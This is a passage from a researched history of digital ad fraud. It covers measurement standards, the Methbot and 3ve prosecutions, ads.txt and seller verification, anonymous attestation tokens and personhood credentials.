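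White Ops went further than the MRC, advising advertisers to rule out technical errors and then treat a persistently large gap between the ads served and the ads its code could examine as invalid. That would penalize botnets for hiding, but also websites whose readers use privacy-protecting browsers. The MRC specifically warns measurers against invalidating traffic because privacy rules have removed some of the data. Keeping a separate "unknown" category is safer for a standard that everyone has to apply, though a buyer with a particular suspicion can still follow White Ops's advice.

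The unknown share can be large. In 2018 White Ops examined more than 50 billion impressions and found that fewer than half allowed the strongest kind of check, in which a script gives the visitor's browser a test that changes each time. For mobile video ads bought directly from websites and apps, the figure was 28.8%. Weaker checks can still support a decision, so the share of impressions that could be classified may have been higher, but much of the measurement relied on methods that the best bots could beat.

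Only customers that the measurer has vetted may see its decision rates, because a table of them would show fraudsters where detection is weakest.

### Filtering late and keeping the method secret

The MRC requires accredited companies to filter after the ad has been served and leaves pre-bid filtering optional, mainly because fraudsters can learn from a block which bots are being detected. For example, a fraudster might run two versions of a bot, one that moves the pointer in straight lines and one that adds a wobble. If a pre-bid filter catches only the first, that version stops receiving ads, and the fraudster knows to keep the second. With post-serve filtering, both versions receive ads, and the measurer later tells the advertiser only what percentage of the whole campaign was SIVT. A pre-bid filter also has to judge from past patterns and the bid request, since the ad has not yet loaded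 and sent back any data.

Fraudsters did learn this way. White Ops found vendors who sorted their bot traffic by verification company, so a buyer could order bots that a particular company's filter would miss. In another case, an advertiser told a supplier that more than 90% of the traffic it sent was bots. The supplier switched that advertiser to paid human visitors, which cut the advertiser's bot rate to 4%. It kept sending the bots to its other customers.

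When filtering happens after an ad has run, the advertiser depends on somebody removing the view from the bill or refunding it. The 2019 study credited much of the fall in losses to DSPs and SSPs that rejected suspicious bid requests before the auction, the kind of filtering the MRC trusted least. The MRC does allow filtering both before and after the ad runs, and says the combination can be particularly effective. It also allows the measurer to judge the visitor in advance but let the ad run anyway, which avoids alerting fraudsters but saves no money at the time. Pre-bid filtering became the subject of a public dispute in 2025.

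Secrecy about methods also disadvantages honest customers. The Media Rating Council (2020) generally requires accredited services to disclose "all methodological aspects" to their customers, but it largely reverses that rule for SIVT. Measurers must take care not to reveal anything that would help someone reverse-engineer their filters, and they may refuse a customer's request for details if they can show an auditor evidence of the risk. In that case, the MRC strongly encourages but does not require them to offer an in-person inspection.

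Websites have even less recourse. A website that loses income over an SIVT finding, as Salon did after an alert from Integral Ad Science, may ask the measurer for an explanation, but the measurer must leave out anything that would compromise its methods. If they still disagree, the website can file a formal request with evidence from another accredited measurer. The original measurer may decline to reconcile the figures. The MRC can then mediate if both parties agree to it, but its opinion is not binding.

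The argument for secrecy is strong for detection rules, because everything a detector examines comes from the visitor's side of the connection, and a bot's author who knows the rules can satisfy them. (A cryptographic signature doesn't have this problem, because its method can be public as long as the key stays private.) The argument is much weaker for error rates, because a fraudster would learn very little from an overall figure for how many bots a filter misses and how many people it rejects. Measurers have to track false positives and any false negatives they know of, but they report them only internally. Customers are entitled to hear about a specialist firm's "past experience with false positives", which is less specific than a rate.

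A test of the kind Tuzhilin wanted looks possible within the MRC's rules, which let measurement companies buy suspected bot traffic for research, provided they remove it from the bills. An auditor could buy some too, mix it with visits from known people, and publish how each filter scored. The results would be out of date as soon as the bots changed, and traffic sold openly would probably be easier to detect than the best bots. The test would still let customers compare measurers without relying on the measurers' own reports.

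### What accreditation can enforce

To be accredited by the MRC, a company applies and submits to annual audits by independent accountants. In 2020 the MRC was auditing about 110 products, including television and radio ratings. For invalid traffic, the auditors examine the company's detection methods, the evidence for its rules, and whether the staff responsible for data quality are independent of sales. After discovering a new kind of invalid traffic, an accredited company has to recheck at least the previous 14 days of data, if it still holds them, and tell customers about any material error.

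An accredited measurer can report a low rate of invalid traffic even if the true rate is several times higher, because the MRC usually treats an error as material only when it reaches 5% of the reported activity. PPC Land cites a 2026 measurement by Integral Ad Science that put invalid traffic at about 1.2% of impressions worldwide. If the true figure were 5%, the filter would have missed about three-quarters of the invalid traffic, but the error of 3.8 points would still fall below the threshold. The MRC does tell companies to build controls that catch smaller errors, and auditors can set a lower threshold for very large campaigns.

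Many of the companies subject to the standard helped write it. The working group included Google, Facebook, Amazon, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and White Ops, along with advertisers such as Procter & Gamble and General Motors. Their involvement gave the group people who knew how detection works, but it may also help explain why the compulsory part requires so little beyond lists.

Participation is voluntary, and the MRC's main sanction is to withhold or withdraw accreditation. The MRC cannot order a refund, change an invoice or stop an ad from running. If an accredited company depends on an important partner that refuses to be audited, the company only has to record the refusal. An accredited measurer must remove GIVT from the counts used for billing, but whether the advertiser pays on those counts depends on its contract with the seller.

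The MRC could not impose financial consequences for invalid traffic, but some advertisers did so through their contracts. The company with the smallest loss in the 2015 Bot Baseline had agreements stating that it would not pay for bots, and it monitored its ads continuously to enforce them. A participant in the 2018 study based its final payments on the number of impressions that an outside measurer had not classed as SIVT. In both cases, buyer and seller could refer to the standard's definition of invalid traffic. A small advertiser that buys through automated auctions may have little chance to negotiate such a clause.

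In April 2024 the MRC issued an interim update covering privacy restrictions that reduce the data available to detectors, connected-TV apps that pose as other apps, and reporting by property (individual website or app). Until then the standard had required SIVT figures only for the campaign as a whole. MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting* quotes Ron Pinelli, the MRC's head of digital standards, as saying that buyers could now avoid sites above a certain threshold. Reporting by property gave up a little secrecy, because a fraudster who runs several sites and can see such a report could compare their scores.

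The change was partly a response to "made-for-advertising" sites, which publish cheap pages mainly to carry ads and may have entirely human readers. The MRC left buyers to judge the quality of these sites and of sites written by AI. In 2026 it had to consider the harder question of whether a visit from a person's AI agent should count.

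## 2016–2022: fake websites, public lists of authorised sellers and criminal cases

The threat of losing the Media Rating Council's accreditation does not deter criminals who never applied for it. Between 2016 and 2022, the ad industry tried two other ways of dealing with people who sold ads on websites they did not own. Some companies helped the FBI identify the culprits, and websites began publishing lists of the companies allowed to sell their ads.

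### Methbot and 3ve

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian citizen, ran an advertising network called Media Methane, which other networks paid to place ads on websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), from September 2014 he and his colleagues instead loaded the ads on nearly blank pages, using more than 1,900 rented servers in Dallas and elsewhere. They imitated more than 5,000 domains by labelling each page with the address of a well-known website, a trick called domain spoofing. The industry named the operation Methbot.

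Zhukov's programmers also faked the visitors, making the servers move an imaginary mouse, scroll, stop videos midway and appear to be signed in to Facebook. A list of data-centre addresses could still have exposed the servers, so Zhukov leased more than 650,000 IP addresses, which are hard to fake, and entered false details in the public registers that show who uses each one. In May 2016 a colleague had a leasing company relabel about 261,000 addresses from "commercial" or "datacenter" to "ISP", as if they served home internet customers. By December 2016 Zhukov was offering a prospective partner 20–50 million impressions a day that could pass several security companies' filters.

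On one day that October, the group recorded 16 million faked impressions and $56,000 in revenue, or $3.50 per thousand. When White Ops exposed Methbot in December, it estimated the takings at $3 million to $5 million a day. Intermediaries took fees before the group was paid, but fees cannot account for a fifty-fold gap. A court later put the loss from the whole scheme at $7.6 million, which Methbot would have earned in under three days at White Ops's rate. The court relied on Google's payment data, which may leave out ads sold elsewhere, but the group's own records also suggest takings well below White Ops's estimate.

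Sergey Ovsyannikov, a citizen of Kazakhstan, had bought traffic from the Methbot group and advised it on avoiding detection. From December 2015 he led a second operation, which the industry called 3ve. It used hacked computers in homes and offices, more than 1.7 million of them at one point, to load fake pages in a browser window hidden from the computers' owners. The pages imitated more than 86,000 domains. Ovsyannikov's software also checked whether security companies had flagged a computer's address. He warned others not to send traffic from a flagged computer to any SSP that relied on the company that had flagged it. The operation took in more than $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017.

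Intermediaries had little reason to ask where this traffic came from. In December 2016 an ad network employee, who was not among the defendants, sent Ovsyannikov a list of websites whose ad space sold well and asked him for more traffic. The next day a colleague added ten of those websites to a list headed "New companies for spoofing". In March 2017 the network paid Ovsyannikov's company more than $340,000.

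### How investigators got from traffic to names

White Ops published Methbot's IP addresses on 20 December 2016, along with an email account the group had used to register more than 1,400 of them. The group deleted over 26,000 emails from that account, and one programmer deleted another 96,000 from his own. Prosecutors could still describe what the programmer's emails contained.

At Zhukov's trial, prosecutors had to connect bots to IP addresses, the addresses to Zhukov, and Zhukov to the money. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Zhukov* (2023) describes the evidence. A detection manager from White Ops testified that the addresses on the company's list produced signals typical of bots. An FBI computer scientist testified that almost all the addresses she found on Zhukov's drive were on that list. A Google manager calculated what advertisers had paid for ads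 sent to those addresses, and invoices, contracts and bank transfers tied payments from one customer, Verta Media, to the operation. Zhukov objected that IP addresses can be forged. The judges accepted that some might have been, but found that the evidence contradicted his claim that other people's addresses accounted for much of the traffic.

Prosecutors also had to prove intent, which the industry standard leaves out. Zhukov argued that some customers wanted bot traffic, for instance to raise a website's ratings. Traffic logs could not have settled whether that was true, but the group's own words helped settle it. Its programmers had chosen names such as "MethBrowser" and "FakeClient" for their code, and Zhukov had called himself the "king of fraud". The trial judge did not believe his account.

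With 3ve, an IP address led only to the innocent owner of a hacked computer. The evidence against Ovsyannikov came from a spreadsheet of the operation's servers in his cloud storage, messages explaining how the bots worked, and transfers from ad networks to his company's bank account. After Malaysian police arrested him in October 2018, the FBI searched 89 servers at 11 US hosting companies and redirected traffic from the domains that helped run the botnet. In *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York thanked White Ops and Google for helping with the investigation, and authorities in about ten countries for helping with the arrests and the takedown.

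Neither the companies nor the police could have done this alone. White Ops and Google had the traffic and payment records but could not search a drive or seize a bank account. The FBI could do both, but it needed the companies' logs to connect the addresses on Zhukov's drive to the fraudulent traffic.

### Eight defendants and three convictions

In November 2018 prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a 13-count indictment charging eight people with wire fraud, computer intrusion, identity theft and money laundering. Police had arrested three of them: Zhukov in Bulgaria, Ovsyannikov in Malaysia and his colleague Yevgeniy Timchenko in Estonia. The other five, all Russian citizens or residents, were at large.

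All three of those arrested were convicted. Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty in September 2019. A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021, and that November a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million, according to the US Attorney's Office in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*. By May 2022, when the office published *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*, courts had also sentenced Ovsyannikov and Timchenko, and Switzerland had handed over $15.1 million of 3ve's proceeds. Aleksandr Isaev, who co-owned Ovsyannikov's network, was still at large.

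Methbot ran for more than two years before White Ops's report, and nearly two more years passed before Zhukov was indicted. He spent 27 months in custody before his trial, mainly because of the pandemic and a change of lawyer. He was sentenced seven years after Methbot started.

Prosecutions like these are rare and cover very little of the money lost to ad fraud. Methbot and 3ve together cost advertisers about $36 million over several years. White Ops and the ANA projected losses of $6.5 billion for 2017. Even if that projection was ten times too high, the two cases would equal less than 6% of that year's fraud. The prosecutions also depended on the suspects being in countries that would arrest them.

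### A public list of sellers

Domain spoofing worked because buyers could not easily check who had the right to sell a website's ads. IAB's *Trustworthy Supply Chain* (2017) noted that well-known websites seemed to have more ad space on sale than anyone could explain. In May 2017 the IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt, in which "ads" stands for Authorized Digital Sellers. A website publishes a text file at a fixed address, such as dailynews.example/ads.txt, with one line for each seller it has authorised:

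`exchange.example, 12345, DIRECT`

The line names an ad exchange (a marketplace that auctions ad space) and gives the seller's account number there. DIRECT means that the website controls the account, and RESELLER means that another company does. Suppose a fraudster with account 777 offers space on a fake dailynews.example page:

1. A DSP receives a bid request that gives the website as dailynews.example, the exchange as exchange.example and the seller's account as 777.
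2. The DSP looks up dailynews.example/ads.txt.
3. It searches for a line that contains both exchange.example and 777.
4. It finds only account 12345, so it does not bid.

The fraudster cannot add a line for account 777 without access to the newspaper's web server. Putting the newspaper's own account number in the bid request would not help either, because the newspaper would then receive the money, as *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) points out.

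The ads.txt check requires no secret detection method and no judgement about whether a visitor is human, but buyers have to make it. In May 2018, a year after ads.txt appeared, a hacked computer at a business in Blue Point, New York, was still loading a fabricated page with an ad for a nearby hospital.

### Adding the resellers

Ads often pass through several companies, and ads.txt alone does not show a buyer all of them. The IAB therefore added two more records. Each exchange or SSP publishes a sellers.json file, which lists the accounts it pays and marks each as a publisher (a website or its owner), an intermediary or both. The supply-chain object is part of the bid request and lists, in order, every company that has handled the sale.

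Suppose dailynews.example sells through ssp.example, which passes the space on to exchange.example. The DSP can check each step:

| Claim in the supply-chain object | Where the DSP looks | What it should find |
|---|---|---|
| exchange.example got the space from account 888 | exchange.example's sellers.json | 888 belongs to ssp.example, an intermediary |
| ssp.example got it from account 12345 | ssp.example's sellers.json | 12345 belongs to dailynews.example, a publisher |
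| The website allowed both sales | dailynews.example/ads.txt | 12345 at ssp.example as DIRECT, and 888 at exchange.example as RESELLER |

The companies in the chain write most of these records themselves. The rules allow an exchange to mark a seller's name and domain as confidential, and the buyer then cannot complete the check.

### Adoption and errors

Websites adopted ads.txt quickly. Olejnik's *Enhancing user transparency in online ads ecosystem with site self-disclosures* measured a 178-fold increase in adoption while the standard was still new, to more than 18.1% of the 100,000 most popular sites. Many popular sites sell no ads through auctions, so that share understates the standard's success. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) followed the top 100,000 sites for 15 months and found that more than 60% of those that sold ads by real-time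 auction had adopted it. Exchanges mostly respected the files, but some major ones still bought impressions from sellers that a site had not authorised.

Commercial pressure helped, because the exchange OpenX was blocking unauthorised resellers by the end of March 2018 and a missing line could lose a reseller its sales. The same pressure made the files less reliable. Digiday reported that resellers were asking websites to list them even when they had no business relationship, and that websites misspelled sellers' names, which led buyers to skip their ads by mistake.

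Vekaria and colleagues measured the errors in February 2022. They paired each of 251 misinformation websites with an ordinary website of similar popularity, using only sites that had an ads.txt file. They then compared the files with the exchanges' sellers.json records.

| Problem in the website's ads.txt file | Ordinary sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Lists an account number that the exchange does not | 65% | 83% |
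| Calls a reseller's account direct | 51% | 64% |
| Calls a direct account a reseller's | 47% | 65% |
| Claims several accounts where the exchange lists one | 33% | 49% |

Misinformation sites did worse on every measure, but the errors are a poor test for fraud because they are so common on other sites. A buyer that rejected every site listing an unknown account number would lose 65% of the ordinary sites. Buyers can instead reject only the faulty lines in a file, but even a correct line does not rule out abuse.

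### Shared seller accounts

Exchanges allow websites to share an account number because one company may own several sites and sell all their ads through one account. Vekaria and colleagues show how this lets a fake site pass the check. Suppose an exchange has vetted sportsnews.example and given it an account, which it legitimately shares with its basketball site. It then lets an unrelated site, fakesportsnews.example, use the number in return for a share of the revenue. The fake site lists the number in its own ads.txt file, and the exchange's sellers.json file shows that the account exists. The buyer could notice that the account belongs to a different domain, but the same is true of the basketball site. To tell the two apart, the buyer would need to know which company owns each website, and neither standard requires anyone to publish that.

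The industry calls this dark pooling. The site sharing its account may be honest, because an intermediary can put unrelated websites under one account number. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) cites reports of websites that followed instructions to list accounts they did not control and ended up sharing those accounts with unrelated sites.

Among the 100,000 most popular websites, Vekaria and colleagues found about 79,000 account numbers that appeared in more than one site's file. About 8,700 of these also appeared on at least one misinformation site. Of those 8,700, 85% were shared by websites with different owners, compared with 41% of the rest. They were also shared by more websites, 412 on average compared with 20. The researchers took this as support for the idea that misinformation sites use large pools to launder their ad space. However, size alone could produce much of the pattern,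 since an account shared by 412 websites is more likely than one shared by 20 to include a misinformation site and websites with different owners.

Their live test is better evidence. They loaded 669 misinformation websites in an automated browser, recorded the ad traffic and looked for account numbers that belonged to someone else. They confirmed 297 shared accounts across 38 exchanges, 120 of them issued by Google and 48 by the exchange PubMatic. Websites with different owners shared at least 203 of the accounts. Fifteen of those belonged to partners in a Google programme that lets one company manage many websites' ads through a single account. The misinformation sites broke Google's own content rules, and Google's public documents did not make clear whether Google or its partners should have checked them.

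Advertisers were mostly unaware of this. Ads from 55 well-known brands, including Nike and Microsoft, appeared on the misinformation sites. More than half of the sites with a shared account carried at least one such ad, against fewer than a third of those without, although sites with more sales partners may simply have had more chances of both. The researchers wrote to all 55 brands and 11 replied. Eight said they had not known or intended it, and four confirmed that they were paying for or using a service meant to prevent it, in two cases from Integral Ad Science. One brand could not find the website in the logs from its DSP, and suspected dark pooling. (The automated browser was itself a bot, with random mouse movements and no data-centre address, and advertisers paid for the ads it saw.)

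Exchanges are best placed to stop the practice because they issue the accounts. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) argues that they have no incentive to do so, since they would then trade less ad space. Mungamuru and Weis's argument that competition rewards a careful network is weaker here, because advertisers can hardly reward an exchange for excluding bad accounts if they cannot tell which accounts are bad.

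### Following the money

Even a complete and accurate list of sellers would not show how much of an advertiser's money each company kept. ISBA, the trade body for UK advertisers, commissioned the accounting firm PwC to find out (ISBA, 2020). Fifteen large advertisers, including Unilever and Tesco, agreed to let PwC trace their spending to 12 leading publishers. PwC tried to match each advertiser's records of an impression with the publisher's records of it.

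PwC could match only 31 million of 267 million impressions, or 12%. Of each pound spent on those, publishers received 51p, and agencies, DSPs, SSPs and other technology companies took 34p in identifiable fees. PwC could not attribute the remaining 15p to anyone. That unattributed share ranged from nothing to 86% across individual supply chains.

PwC could not say what the missing 15% was, though many people would read it as theft. Possible explanations included hidden fees, currency conversion, resale between technology companies, and gaps in the data that forced PwC to estimate. The 15% is an average for the 12% of impressions that PwC could match, and the figure for the other 88% may have been higher or lower. All the participants were volunteers from the most reputable part of the market, and PwC thought the rest would look no better.

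PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* argues that its main finding was how hard it was to get usable data. Up to four companies had to approve the release of a single dataset. Companies recorded dates, currencies and revenue in different formats, and the study took nine months longer than planned. The 15 advertisers used nearly 300 different supply chains to reach the 12 publishers, and their ads appeared on an average of 40,524 websites each, too many to vet by hand.

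According to *Unknown delta* (Birmingham, 2023), a follow-up study put the unattributable share in the low single digits, but critics pointed out that 96% of impressions still could not be fully tracked. Better records and closer attention from advertisers probably both helped lower the share. The fall is good news about the spending PwC could trace, but it is weak evidence about the rest.

A similar US study for the ANA covered $123 million of spending by 21 advertisers. It found that 36 cents of each dollar entering a DSP reached consumers. This figure is not comparable with ISBA's 51p because the ANA also deducted money spent on bots, ads that nobody could see and made-for-advertising sites. Fees accounted for only 29 of the 64 cents that did not reach consumers.

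### What a listing proves

A website that publishes an accurate ads.txt file can stop strangers from selling ads in its name, if buyers check the file. Methbot depended on such sales. But a fraudster can register a cheap website, open an account, list it correctly in the site's ads.txt file and send bots there. Every check in the table above would pass, because the seller is authorised and only the visitors are fake. The buyer would still be paying for bots, though the fraudster would lose the higher prices that a famous newspaper's name attracts.

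Being listed also doesn't mean that a seller has been vetted. A website may add a reseller because the reseller asked, and an exchange may approve an intermediary without looking at the websites behind it. Operators of AI agents have begun to publish lists of public keys, which have the same limit. They can stop one company's bot from posing as another's, but they don't show that the listed company's agents behave well.

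## 2019–2023: attempts to prove that a visitor's device or person is genuine

Ads.txt let buyers check who was selling an ad, but it did not help them detect fake visitors. Detectors still had to judge visitors from evidence that the visitors' own software supplied. Attestation replaces some of that evidence with confirmation from a third party that already knows something about the device or its owner, such as the phone's manufacturer. The third party confirms that the device or person is genuine, and the website receives a signed token as proof.

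Browser makers had their own reason to want this. The screen sizes, fonts and other details that help websites spot bots also help them track people, so each new privacy restriction made detection harder. A token could replace those details without revealing who the visitor was.

### How an anonymous token works

Most of these schemes descend from Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, adopted in 2017 to deal with abuse from the anonymity network Tor. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, set out the general design. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022 for iPhones and Macs, follow it:

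1. A website asks the visitor's device for a token from an issuer that the website trusts, such as Cloudflare.
2. The device asks an attester to vouch for it. Here the attester is Apple, which checks that the device is genuine.
3. The device picks a random token number, disguises it and sends the disguised version to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
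5. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number, and sends both to the website.
6. The website checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has already used the token.

The signature in steps 3 to 5 is a blind signature, illustrated here with unrealistically small numbers and calculations that use remainders after dividing by 33. The issuer's public key is 3 and its private key is 7. The device picks 19 as its token number and 2 as a secret number. It multiplies 19 by 2³ to get 152, and sends the remainder, 20. The issuer raises 20 to the power of its private key and returns the remainder, 26. The device divides 26 by its secret number and gets 13. The website raises 13 to the power of the public key and gets 2,197. The remainder is 19, which matches the token number, so the signature is valid.

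The issuer has seen 20 and 26, while the website has seen 19 and 13. They cannot match the two pairs even if they compare records, because a token number of 23 and a secret number of 4 would also have produced 20. Cryptographers call this property unlinkability. It covers only the token, since the website still sees the visitor's IP address. An issuer could also track one person by signing their tokens with a special key, so devices need a way to check that everyone gets the same key.

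Google built a related scheme, Private State Tokens, into Chrome. A website that already knows the user vouches for them, rather than a device maker. According to Google, the evidence might be a completed purchase, continued use of an account or a good score on its reCAPTCHA bot test. A shop could issue tokens to a regular customer's browser, and a news site that the customer has never visited could redeem one.

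An anonymous token is only as reliable as the easiest check its issuer accepts. An issuer that accepts only recent phones shuts out everyone else. If it also accepts a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots), a bot that solves the puzzle gets the same token as a person with a new iPhone, and the website can't tell them apart. Tokens are also easy to pass on. Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack", in which many devices collect tokens and give them to a single visitor to use. An issuer can limit how many tokens each device gets, and a website can insist on a token made after its request, but a bot could still forward each request to a rented phone.

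### Web Environment Integrity

In April 2023 four Google engineers proposed a stronger form of attestation for the web, and their first argument for it concerned advertising. In *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023) wrote that ads fund many websites but that advertisers "can only afford to pay for humans to see the ads". The uses they listed included detecting non-human ad traffic, fake social media engagement, cheating in games and stolen accounts.

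Under the proposal, a web page would ask for a token tied to one request, so that nobody could reuse it for another. The attester, normally the maker of the operating system, would sign a statement containing its own name, such as "Google Play", and a verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. The engineers had not decided whether the statement should also name the browser or include a way to limit requests from a single device. They ruled out a unique device identifier, and the token would contain no information about the person using the device.

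Wiser and colleagues rejected Privacy Pass because its tokens are too anonymous. If a visitor with a valid token turns out to be a bot, the website cannot help the attester find out which check failed. They thought that an attester without such feedback would fall behind attackers, so they wanted to let attesters inspect a limited number of cases while preventing large-scale tracking. This trade-off between privacy and feedback resembles Google's difficulty in 2006 in measuring the errors of its click filters.

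Other browser makers objected. Julien Picalausa of Vivaldi, quoted in gHacks' *Brave Browser won't support Google's Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), warned that websites could shut out people using new browsers or any browser the attesters did not trust. Linux users might suffer too. Mozilla also opposed the plan, according to TechRadar's *New Google Chrome browser security plan slammed by experts*. Brave builds its browser on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, but refused to include the feature. Snyder argued on Brave's behalf in *Web Environment Integrity* that the feature would move power from users to large websites, including Google's own.

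The engineers shared part of this concern. They said that any browser meeting basic requirements should be able to get tokens, and they suggested a "holdback", in which each device would withhold the token from a small, random share of websites. Suppose a website's 1,000 visitors are 800 people whose devices can get a token, 100 people whose devices cannot, and 100 bots. With a 10% holdback, 720 visitors would arrive with tokens. Blocking the other 280 would turn away 180 people to stop 100 bots, which few websites would accept.

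The holdback would still allow measurement. Without the bots, 180 of 900 visitors, or 20%, would lack a token, compared with 28% when the bots are included. A verification company could notice this difference by comparing similar websites, although it could not tell which visitors were bots. That might be enough to decide which websites to stop buying from, but not to remove individual views from a bill.

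In *Intent to Prototype*, the thread that announced the plan to Chromium's developers, Wiser (2023) acknowledged that a bot could send no token and pass for a visitor in the holdback, and that anti-fraud companies had already said this made the signal less valuable to them. Rick Byers, one of the developers who approve new Chromium features, replied that any browser without the feature would create the same problem. The central difficulty was that if websites have to serve people without tokens, bots can come without tokens too, but if websites can turn those people away, whoever grants the tokens decides who can use the web.

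Several people in the thread pointed out that mobile apps already excluded some users, since banking apps and even the McDonald's app refused to run on phones whose owners had unlocked full control of the system. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, asked Google to withdraw the proposal. Byers said he would not approve it as it stood, though he wanted Chromium to do more about fake traffic.

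On 2 November 2023, the Android Developers Blog's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) announced that Chrome was no longer considering Web Environment Integrity. Google planned instead to test a narrower version that would check Android apps playing embedded video and audio. Apple's tokens carried a similar risk of exclusion but drew much less protest, which WinBuzzer (2023) attributed to Safari's smaller share of the browser market. In 2025, critics raised the same worry about schemes for signing agents' requests, saying they would create a "choke point".

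### What became of the tokens

Private State Tokens were part of Google's Privacy Sandbox, a project announced in 2019 to let advertising work with less tracking. On 17 October 2025 Google retired most of the project, including its tools for choosing ads and for crediting them with sales. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, cited low adoption as a reason. According to *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026), the experimentation had by then lasted nearly five years.

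Google kept Private State Tokens but cancelled four other proposals before launch, according to the project's status page (Google, 2025). One of them, Probabilistic Reveal Tokens, would have given companies a delayed sample of visitors' IP addresses. Less than three months earlier, *Intent to Ship* (Olsauskas-Warren, 2025) had presented these tokens as a way for businesses to estimate how much fraud they faced. The tokens lost much of their purpose when Google also dropped its plan to hide IP addresses in Chrome.

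The surviving schemes worked in only some browsers. *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)*, from Prosopo, a company that sells bot protection, notes that Private Access Tokens appeared only in Safari and that several browser makers never supported Private State Tokens. A website cannot require a token that most of its visitors cannot get, so it still needs its other bot checks.

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a new attempt, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. Websites with good evidence that a user is a person would issue the tokens. According to TechSpot, a token would show that either a human is involved or an automated agent is acting for one. It would therefore help a website turn away abusive bots, but it wouldn't help an advertiser count only human views.

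The proposal includes rate limits to discourage token sharing, according to a quotation in the forum thread *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass*. The blog rud.is (2026) argues that people will farm tokens anyway, and that the likely remedy is to tie tokens to approved hardware, which caused Google's 2023 proposal to fail. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* may offer a way around this. It describes tokens that only one request can use at a time and that the issuer refunds after use. An issuer can cut off an abuser by refusing the refund, without inspecting the device. That limits what each shared token can do, although a farm with thousands of tokens would still be a problem.

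### One credential per person

A device token does not limit how many devices one person controls. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential for people instead. It relies on their claim that AI can neither pass as a person offline nor break modern cryptography. An issuer, such as a tax authority, would check that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The person could then use the credential online without revealing who they are.

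The credential gives its holder a different pseudonym at each service. In one common design, the holder's device creates the pseudonym by combining a secret number with the service's name and scrambling the result. The holder always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so they cannot use that credential to open a second account there or return after a ban. Services cannot link a holder's pseudonyms to each other, even with the issuer's help.

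Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but there may be several issuers. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers and allows one account per credential, a person can open five accounts. Someone who wants 10,000 fake accounts would have to control the credentials of at least 2,000 people.

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so credentials based on government records would exclude many of them. Adler and colleagues suggest that other issuers could accept different evidence, such as biometrics or confirmation from people who know the applicant, and that websites could require credentials only for extra features. The second suggestion would help less than it appears to, because they also expect people to distrust AI agents that have no credential behind them and concede that people who choose not to verify themselves may find their views discounted.

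Issuers would also have power over everyone who depends on them. A government could deny credentials to dissidents, and any issuer could secretly create credentials for people who do not exist. The paper recommends audits, open-source code and a choice of issuers. But each additional issuer raises the number of accounts that one person can open, so adding issuers to prevent one from dominating weakens protection against fake accounts.

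The cryptography cannot stop someone from lending or selling a credential. The paper predicts that if a service let people use one without limit, "authentication farms" would appear, where people verify themselves repeatedly and hand the accounts to bots. Its proposed remedies are a cap on use at each service, short expiry dates and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. With a cap, someone who sells an account may give up their own place at that service, which should raise the price. The paper claims only that this would greatly reduce the scale of deception.

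### Whether the person is acting now

Even an honest token or credential describes something that was true before the current click.

| Proof | What it can show | Who may be acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Device token | The attester considers the device genuine | The owner, their AI agent, or a bot driving a real phone |
| Token from a familiar website | Someone using this browser earned that website's trust | The same person, their agent, or someone who obtained the token |
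| Personhood credential | A real person enrolled with the issuer | That person, or anyone they gave the account to, including an AI |

Byers pointed out in 2023 that someone could connect a fully attested computer to a keyboard, mouse and monitor controlled by an AI, and the attestation would still be correct. An AI browsing agent doesn't even need that hardware. If the agent that bought the running shoes worked in its user's everyday browser, the shop could receive a valid token without learning whether the person or the agent had ordered ten pairs. Asking for a fingerprint at checkout would show that someone was present to approve the order, but not that anyone had seen the sock ad earlier. Click-farm workers with real phones could pass every check in the table.

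Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a dating app banning AI-written conversations could verify a user at sign-up, but would then have to look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. The app would again be relying on the behavioural detection that credentials were supposed to improve on.

They also suggest using credentials to show that a real person is behind an openly declared agent. If the agent misbehaves, the service can suspend that person's pseudonym and refuse any new agents they send. This accountability is limited. The service can penalize the person without knowing who they are, but a customer cheated by the agent could not sue, because the credential would not reveal whom to sue.

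## 2020–2026: disputes over the companies paid to check ads

Device tokens and personhood credentials did not replace bot detection, so advertisers kept paying verification companies for it. In 2009, Wilbur and Zhu had called for a neutral auditor because a search engine could not convincingly vouch for its own filters. By the 2020s, advertisers could choose among several outside checkers, and the argument was now about whether the checkers' filters worked and whose interests the checkers served.

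### How the checkers earn their money

DoubleVerify is the easiest checker to study because it was a listed company until November 2026. DoubleVerify divided its 2025 revenue like this:

| Who pays | For what | Basis of the charge | 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | "Activation": judging ad space before they buy it | Number of ads | $427.3 million (57%) |
| Advertisers | "Measurement": checking ads after delivery | Number of ads | $249.7 million (33%) |
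| Platforms and websites | Checking the ad space they sell | Contracts with a guaranteed minimum | $71.3 million (10%) |

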